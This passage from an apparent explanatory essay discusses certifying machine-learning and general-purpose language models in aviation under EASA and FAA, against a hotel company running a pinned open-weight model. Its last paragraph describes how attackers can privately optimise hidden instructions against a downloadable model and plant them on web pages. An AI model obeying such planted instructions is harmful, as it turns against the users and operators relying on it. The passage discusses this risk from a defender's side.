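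According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA aims to bound and manage uncertainty rather than demand certainty, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. For a low-risk function whose output is checked, a fixed model and a measured error rate might be enough for acceptance.

### The case against

A model whose weights never change can still behave in ways that nobody has specified. EASA states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it, and it expects an applicant to trace a model from the raw data through each training run. Developers that publish weights often don't publish the data, so the hotel company could not supply this evidence however carefully it tested. It may also have less information than a customer of a closed model, because the AI Act doesn't require developers to document models released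 under a free and open-source licence for the companies that build on them. This exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

This objection is decisive for functions a flight depends on. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no learned components at Levels A and B, and the joint committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. Even at lower levels, neither the FAA nor EASA has published an approval of a general-purpose language model that could serve as a precedent. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US government, still finds it uncertain how to certify machine learning with confidence. The hotel company can do without the training data because the worst likely outcome is a wrong average.

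For the hotel company, attackers are the more serious problem. Anyone can download the same open-weight model, try millions of hidden instructions against it in private, and put the most effective one on a web page. That page will work against the pinned model every time. The company could move to a newer model that resists such attacks better, but its evidence about the old model wouldn't carry over, so it would have to test the new one from the beginning. Avionics developers face the same choice when a defect appears in an accepted component, but they can usually correct the defect and keep the evidence for everything the correction doesn't affect.
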